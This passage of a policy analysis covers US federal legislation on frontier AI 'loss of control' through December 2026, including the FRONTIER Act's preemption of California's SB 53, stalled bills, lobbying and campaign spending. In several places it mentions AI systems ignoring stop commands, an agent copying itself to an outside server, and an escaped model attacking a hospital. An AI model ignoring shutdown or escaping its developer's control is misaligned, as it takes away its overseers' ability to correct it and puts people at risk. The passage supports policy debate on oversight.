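| AI Incident Reporting Act | Disclosure laws, and some state uses of federal reports | None | State duties survive |
| S. 2938 | None expressly | None | State duties survive unless they conflict |

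Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is a sensible test. On loss of control, the FRONTIER Act mostly meets this test for models above its threshold, because its reporting duty is broader than California's, but it does not meet it for smaller models.

### California's reporting duty under a ceiling and a floor

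Suppose a frontier model that runs warehouse robots does not respond to a stop command, and a robot breaks a worker's arm. SB 53 gives the developer 15 days after learning of the accident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, while the FRONTIER Act would require a report to the Under Secretary of Commerce within three days.

Section 9(b) would act as a ceiling on state law. If it covers existing laws, California could no longer demand its own report or fine the company for failing to send one. But if the state's attorney general had opted in to the federal reports, California might learn of this accident sooner than it would today.

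Section 9(b) would prevent California from later adding stricter requirements, such as reports within 24 hours or reports about models that use less compute. To add them, California would have to persuade Congress to change the law for the whole country.

Trahan's November 19 revisions would replace the ceiling with "floor preemption". This would preempt weaker state laws but preserve those more protective than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. California's current rule is slower than the federal one and covers fewer incidents, so it would probably be preempted even under the floor. The floor would mainly protect stronger laws that California might pass later.

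| California rule | Ceiling in section 9(b) | Floor in the November revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days, only after death or injury (the present rule) | Unenforceable | Probably gives way |
| 24 hours, for every loss of control | Barred | Stands |
| 24 hours, only after death or injury | Barred | Unclear: faster but narrower than the federal rule |
| 72 hours, for every loss of control by models above 10^25 operations | Barred | Probably stands |

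The third rule in the table is difficult to apply because "more protective" could refer to each part of a law or to the law as a whole. Comparing the parts would be better. A developer could comply with both federal and state law by reporting injuries within 24 hours and other losses of control within 72. Federal health-privacy rules already take a similar approach, preserving "more stringent" state laws and listing the ways a law can qualify. Trahan's bill could list an earlier deadline, wider coverage and more detailed reports as ways to qualify.

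A federal floor would not necessarily require developers to report twice. SB 53 already allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. The developer in the warehouse example could then file only a federal report, and California could still rely on its own reporting requirement if Congress later weakened the federal one.

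### State law could end before federal rules begin

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no delayed start, so the limits on states would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Most of the federal duties would start later.

| Subject | Limit on states begins | Federal duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Day 0 | When the reporting channel opens, due by day 180 |
| Published safety plans | Day 0 | Day 365 |
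| Yearly compliance audits | Day 0 | Day 365, when developers must have hired an auditor |
| Assessments by licensed organizations | Day 0 | One year after the first suitable licence, so perhaps day 730 |

If the warehouse accident happened on day 60, California could not require a report, and the Under Secretary might have no way to receive one. The developer would still have to tell law enforcement about imminent danger within 24 hours. But an agent that copied itself to an outside server and sat idle would probably not trigger that duty, so its developer could legally go up to six months without reporting it to any government.

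The wait could be longer, because agencies often miss congressional deadlines. Khan cites the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still had not settled how to define an incident that companies must report. Loss of control is probably harder to define than a cyberattack. In her analysis of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan warns that Congress can preempt state law in a day, but building federal tests, standards and a supply of qualified auditors takes years.

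Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order from day 0, and general state laws on negligence and crime would still apply. Supporters can therefore answer that some protection would begin immediately. But the Secretary would have to know about a danger before issuing an order, and incident reports are one of the main ways to find out.

A better arrangement would end each state rule only when the matching federal requirement was in operation. California could enforce its incident-reporting rule until the federal reporting channel opened, and its rule on safety plans until developers had to publish plans under federal law. Some companies would have to follow two sets of rules for a few months. That seems a small burden, because the companies covered by SB 53 already have the staff and procedures to comply with it.

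### The case for one national rule

The White House argues that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), makes a similar argument on behalf of technology companies. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

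CCIA's estimate is weak evidence about the effects of frontier safety laws. About $561 billion of it, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption, a figure based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, and a rule requiring a handful of developers to report escaped models is unlikely to change how quickly hospitals or shops adopt AI.

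At a panel on December 1, Schruers gave a better example of a patchwork: some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Frontier safety laws do not seem to conflict in this way. OpenAI's blueprint itself describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as sharing common requirements, and a developer that meets the shortest reporting deadline will usually meet the longer ones.

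Compliance could still become harder as more states add reporting requirements. If ten states and the federal government each required a different form, a developer might have to file eleven reports in the first days of an emergency, when its engineers are needed to find the escaped model. A single federal form that every state accepts would solve most of this problem, and states could still set stricter deadlines.

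The strongest reason for a national rule is that an escaped model would not stay in one state. A model trained in California could copy itself to a server in Virginia and attack a hospital in Ohio. OpenAI also argues in its blueprint that no private company can match the federal government's access to classified intelligence or its expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Even Fiefia, a prominent defender of state authority, said on the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. These points justify strong federal duties but do not by themselves justify a ban on stricter state requirements.

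### The case for state authority

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" when the June draft appeared. He objected that federal law would set a maximum for state laws instead of a minimum while new harms were still emerging. His organization considered the FRONTIER Act an improvement on the draft but criticized its override of state safeguards.

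Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy", and frontier safety is a good example. California gave Congress a working rule, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors borrowed much of its wording but corrected a weakness by dropping the injury requirement for loss of control. If federal law set a ceiling, no state could test the next improvement in the subjects it covered.

Time limits reduce this drawback only slightly. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the freeze in the June draft. His objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act, whose override has no time limit. The act's narrower list of subjects partly offsets this, since it leaves states free to act on shutdown and many other matters.

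In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the draft's freeze to strike down state measures, Broadband Breakfast reports. The worry is reasonable for both House texts. A company with a large legal budget could spend years in court arguing for broad readings of where development ends or what "new" means. A small state might drop its law rather than pay to defend it.

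Supporters of preemption can reply that a floor also invites lawsuits over which laws are more protective, and that it would let one large state set the terms for companies that serve the whole country. California's rules may determine how a developer tests a model used by Texans, who cannot vote in California. The objection to one state setting the terms is stronger for rules that change what a model does than for a duty to report accidents to the government.

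Butler said on the panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, then leave direct conflicts to the ordinary rules of preemption. Schruers said the industry's aim was "a harmonized national approach" and not preemption for its own sake. Their positions may be closer than they sound, because if the federal duties were as strict as the strictest state's, other states would have little reason to add their own. Companies would then face nearly uniform rules even if federal law did not bar stricter state laws. But they could not count on that uniformity lasting, and some want a guarantee that it will.

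Trahan's floor would remove most of that guarantee, the main thing the FRONTIER Act offered to industry and to Republicans who want a single standard. With majorities in both chambers from January 2027, Democrats have less need to give up state authority to get safety rules. But they will still be short of 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever they pass.

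## Why no bill had passed by December 2026

By December 1, 2026, no federal bill on loss of control had advanced far enough to face a filibuster or a veto. As far as the public record shows, no committee had held a hearing or a markup on a bill that would require developers to test for, report or stop a loss of control. Several explanations are plausible, but each fits some of the bills much better than others.

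### The committee record

| Bill | Furthest recorded step |
|---|---|
| S. 5616 (Romney and others) | Referral to Senate Commerce, December 2024 |
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Referral to Senate Commerce, September 29, 2025 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Referral to House Energy and Commerce, June 25, 2026 |
| Eleven bills from the Great American AI Act draft | Approval by House Science, July 2026 |
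| S. 5061 (Warner) | Introduction, July 21, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Referral to House Energy and Commerce and House Science, July 23, 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduction, July 23, 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduction, September 2026 |
| Warner-Schatz-Kim bill | Request for a Senate vote, which a Republican objection blocked |

Senator Romney introduced S. 5616 about two weeks before that Congress and his own term ended, so no committee could realistically have considered it before it lapsed. The other four sponsors stayed in the Senate and could have reintroduced it in January 2025, but none of them appears to have done so.

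S. 2938 had fourteen months to pass, but neither of its sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, sat on the Commerce Committee. They depended on the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, to advance the bill, and he favoured lighter rules and had published his own plan for AI. The two senators asked for a vote in September 2026 and did not get one.

The House made slightly more progress. The June draft covered research funding, school curricula and workforce programmes as well as frontier safety, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan split it up by subject. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July, though the article does not make it entirely clear whether all eleven went to that committee. None had reached the House floor by September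 17.

The FRONTIER Act, which contains the loss-of-control provisions, was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped the committee would hold a hearing in November, followed by a combined bill that the House could vote on in December. The hearing seems not to have happened. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, by late November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

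### Who sets the agenda

Senator Ben Ray Luján wrote to the Senate's leaders that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (quoted in Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He meant that many committees have a claim to it, including those covering national security, energy and financial markets. This was a problem for the June draft, but its sponsors largely got around it by splitting the text. It doesn't explain why S. 2938 and Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act hadn't passed, since each needed to go through only one committee.

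The priorities of committee chairs explain more. In July 2026 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved 17 bills in one markup. Two dealt with the effect of data centres on electricity bills and passed 52 to 0 and 44 to 0. The committee also approved H.R. 9616 and H.R. 9617, on environmental technology and the recovery of minerals. Both were newer than Moran's H.R. 9477, since the House numbers bills in order of introduction. The committee therefore had time for AI and for recent bills, but not for incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act may have arrived too late for that session.

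In the House, the decision to hold a vote belonged mainly to Speaker Mike Johnson. In September, 107 Democrats asked him to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session. Johnson told CNN that rushing into "some sort of emergency session" would lose the race with China, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

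Members can force a vote against the Speaker's wishes with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures. But a bill normally has to spend 30 legislative days in committee first, and the House met on too few days that autumn for the FRONTIER Act to qualify before the election.

A senator can try to pass a bill more quickly by bypassing committee and asking the full Senate for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The Republican objection to the Warner-Schatz-Kim bill was probably of this kind. If so, it shows that at least one senator opposed immediate passage, but it is little evidence of how a vote would have gone.

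Democrats ran the Senate in 2023 and 2024, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, wanted AI legislation, so Republican control of the agenda cannot explain why no bill passed in those years. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) point out in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI and personal data failed in that period despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg put part of the blame on his nine AI Insight Forums, which were closed to the press and the public. Secrecy probably made it harder to build public support, but Russell, Bengio and Amodei had testified about rogue systems at an open hearing in July 2023, and that did not lead to a law either.

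### The White House and its voluntary accord

President Trump opposed binding rules and could veto any bill that passed, which gave Republican leaders a strong reason not to schedule a vote that would be difficult for their colleagues. On September 14, 2026, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Several Republicans, including Hawley, Moran and Obernolte, sponsored safety bills anyway, but none chaired a committee that held one of those bills.

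This explanation also fails for the earliest proposals. President Biden's administration had asked Congress for AI policies after his 2023 executive order, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. But the Blumenthal-Hawley framework never became a bill in that Congress, and the text of S. 5616 came eight months after its framework.

The Trump administration also did not oppose government power over frontier models as such. When the Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models, it reserved the right to reconsider, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). In July the administration considered an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. It also gave AI companies an unpublished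 draft of its testing standards, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Officials had more freedom under these arrangements than most of the bills would have given them, because no statute specified what they had to prove before restricting a model. That made some members of Congress more eager to legislate. The five Democratic senators who complained in August about opaque reviews also wrote that a predictable process "requires a statutory framework", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

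On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding" but that nobody can enforce it in court. A company that dismissed its auditor would therefore owe no fine under the accord, whereas the FRONTIER Act would fine a large developer up to $1 million a day for skipping its audit.

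The accord may have given reluctant members a reason to wait to see whether self-policing works, but it came too late to explain why earlier bills had stalled. It probably didn't stop the Senate negotiations between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar either, since reporters described those as deadlocked on the day of the signing.

### Campaign money and lobbying

AI companies and investors put large sums into the 2026 elections through two rival networks of super PACs, which may spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

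Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million.

The side that wants more regulation seems to have spent more. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* relays CNBC's count of federal filings up to October 20, 2026:

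| Network | Primaries | General election | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $26 million | About $8 million | About $34 million |
| Groups for stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million | $39 million |

CNBC put the total at about $78.5 million, so the table leaves roughly $5.5 million unassigned. Stan gives a final figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, based on writer Molly White's tracker.

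These totals do not fit a simple account in which industry money bought inaction, but the threat of campaign spending can deter legislators without buying a majority. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier safety. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is hard to say what the money achieved. The race might still have deterred some members of Congress from sponsoring or cosponsoring a bill, but no vote exists that would show whether it did.

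Timing also limits how much Leading the Future can explain. It began in August 2025, after S. 5616 had lapsed and only a month before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938. Its threat also weakened as the campaign went on. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and linked this to public anger about data centres and jobs. The candidate the network spent the most on in the general election, a Republican running for Senate in South Carolina, lost in November despite $4.8 million in support.

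Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Stan reports that the network finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Spending on federal races explains only part of the difference. Some of the $140 million may have been pledges, or may have paid for state campaigns and running costs.

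Lobbying over particular clauses is better documented. For example, Anthropic reportedly objected during the Senate talks to a lasting power of injunction, and OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. A July CNBC report, reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026), describes the companies as trying to shape the first national AI law. By mid-2026, at least some of the largest developers wanted a federal law on their own terms. Their bargaining could slow a bill even if none of them were trying to kill it, an explanation that fits the Senate negotiators' draft better than any other proposal.

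### Supporters who wanted different bills

Members of Congress who wanted federal rules for frontier AI disagreed about what those rules should be. Their main bills relied on four different departments, one of which does not exist yet. Members who favoured one approach had no particular reason to work on another, and the choice of department also affects which committee gets the bill.

The argument over state laws divided them further. When the June draft appeared, AI safety advocates, labour groups and other civil society organisations criticised its three-year override. The Washington Examiner called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported that industry groups also opposed it. Obernolte and Trahan dropped the unpopular freeze and wrote a narrower override into the FRONTIER Act. Support for the bill then grew from five cosponsors in early September, according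 to the U.S. House of Representatives record, to eleven by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Obernolte and Trahan then began to disagree with each other about state laws.

Disagreement among supporters is therefore a good explanation for why the June draft and the FRONTIER Act had not passed, but a poor one for S. 2938. That bill leaves state laws in place and had the support of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that most disliked the June draft. Hardly anyone in the safety movement opposed it, but it still got no hearing.

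Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both the large developers and the safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party auditing, and he thought that part of the debate could move quickly. A bill covering only those subjects might have passed sooner, but it would have omitted emergency orders. Republicans who wanted a national standard would also have had little reason to vote for it unless it limited state regulation.

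### Alarm came late, and so did the bills

Until the summer of 2026, members of Congress could treat loss of control as a prediction. Liccardo argued that Congress was repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm. Lack of urgency is a reasonable explanation for why S. 5616 did not pass and why S. 2938 did not pass in its first ten months. A working group formed by Schumer had recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and its safeguards, but Congress did little to follow up, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*.

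The breach of Hugging Face in July increased political pressure for legislation. Warner introduced S. 5061 on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, and two House bills followed within 48 hours, although their sponsors had drafted them earlier. In September Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators. A CNBC survey found that 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress had passed rules, and 32 percent did not.

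None of this produced a vote on the safety bills. Alarm may be necessary for technology regulation, but it evidently isn't enough. Parents and legislators have pressed for years for a federal law on children's online safety, for example, and a bipartisan bill has repeatedly stalled.

The election calendar made the delay worse. When Congress returned on September 14, the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign. No committee could have held a hearing and a markup on the FRONTIER Act and sent it to the floor in that time. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled on September 23, had even less chance.

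Lack of time is a weaker explanation for Congress's failure to pass a bill after the election. Senators introduced a bill on federal permits in September, and the House passed the Senate's version on December 1 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *House Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American Energy*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act had been introduced about two months before that bill. However, Congress had argued about permits for years, so its leaders knew roughly what a compromise would contain. Congress had no agreed text for frontier AI in November, and by then this was probably a bigger obstacle than the lack of time.

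### What Congress did enact

Congress has passed some legislation on advanced AI, but none of it requires private developers to test for a loss of control or report one. The main legislation it has passed is the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which includes provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI systems (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

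Section 1535 of that act creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Defense Department. The committee is one of the few bodies legally required to study systems more advanced than today's, up to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can). It also helps the department plan how to adopt, govern and oversee these systems. But it advises the military on the military's own choices. It has no authority to inspect an unreleased model at OpenAI, and it could not have ordered the company to stop its agents in July 2026.

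An earlier defence act, for fiscal year 2025, explicitly addresses human control, but only of nuclear weapons. Under the act, it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use them. This policy does not cover a commercial agent that ignores a stop command.

Spending laws did a little to build expertise. A bipartisan package for fiscal 2026, which was close to final passage at the end of January, allowed up to $10 million for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also set aside at least $55 million for AI measurement at the department's standards institute (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The June draft would have authorised ten times the centre's $10 million each year.

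On December 1, 2026, Congress was still negotiating the defence act for fiscal 2027. The most prominent AI proposals for it were limits on chip exports. One, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and ban remote access to them. Export controls affect who can train a frontier model, so they might slow a Chinese developer, but they would not require an American developer to keep control of its own systems.

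### The next Congress

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in November 2026, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. An exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, but voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which suggests that data centres mattered more than AI to many people. A member of Congress could respond to that result with a law on electricity prices that did not address loss of control.

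New committee chairs will remove one of 2026's obstacles. Senator Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would normally take over from Cruz, and her framework covers loss of control. Warner may chair the Intelligence Committee. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 as a state senator, will enter the House with plans for independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protection. Lieu intends to press again for the AI Kill Switch Act, which, like every other bill, will have to be reintroduced.

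Some members want a special committee to take charge of AI. Senator Ruben Gallego asked for one on September 9 and Luján on September 24. In November Senator John Hickenlooper proposed it to both candidates for Democratic leader and withheld his endorsement. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, supported a joint House-Senate committee. Schumer, who had taken no position, beat him on December 1. In the House, the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had declined to rule out a select panel, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Cruz said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

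A select committee would help less with passing bills than its supporters may hope. Luján's version would hold hearings, develop recommendations and coordinate existing committees without displacing them. If it recommended a duty to report escaped models, the Commerce Committee would still have to approve the bill. The select committee's advantage would be a permanent staff who understand the technology, but members could also get this by hiring more experts for existing committees. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. It is an informal group, so it has no power to demand evidence.

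Subpoenas are the one important tool Democrats can use from January without Republican help. A committee chair could demand OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face breach, including any the company left out of its published report. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists many promised inquiries, though several of the latest concern Nvidia's chip sales, surveillance and search engines. An investigation could show legislators what a useful breach report would have to contain, although it can't create a duty to report the next breach.

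Democrats have 56 senators, so they need four Republicans to end debate on an ordinary bill. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House to override him. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", so four Republican votes in the Senate for a narrow bill on testing or incident reports seem attainable. It would be difficult to get 11 for such a bill, or even four for a ban on superintelligence.

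The annual defence act may offer the best chance of passing such provisions, because it can survive a veto. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it left Section 230 in place. Congress overrode him within days, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.
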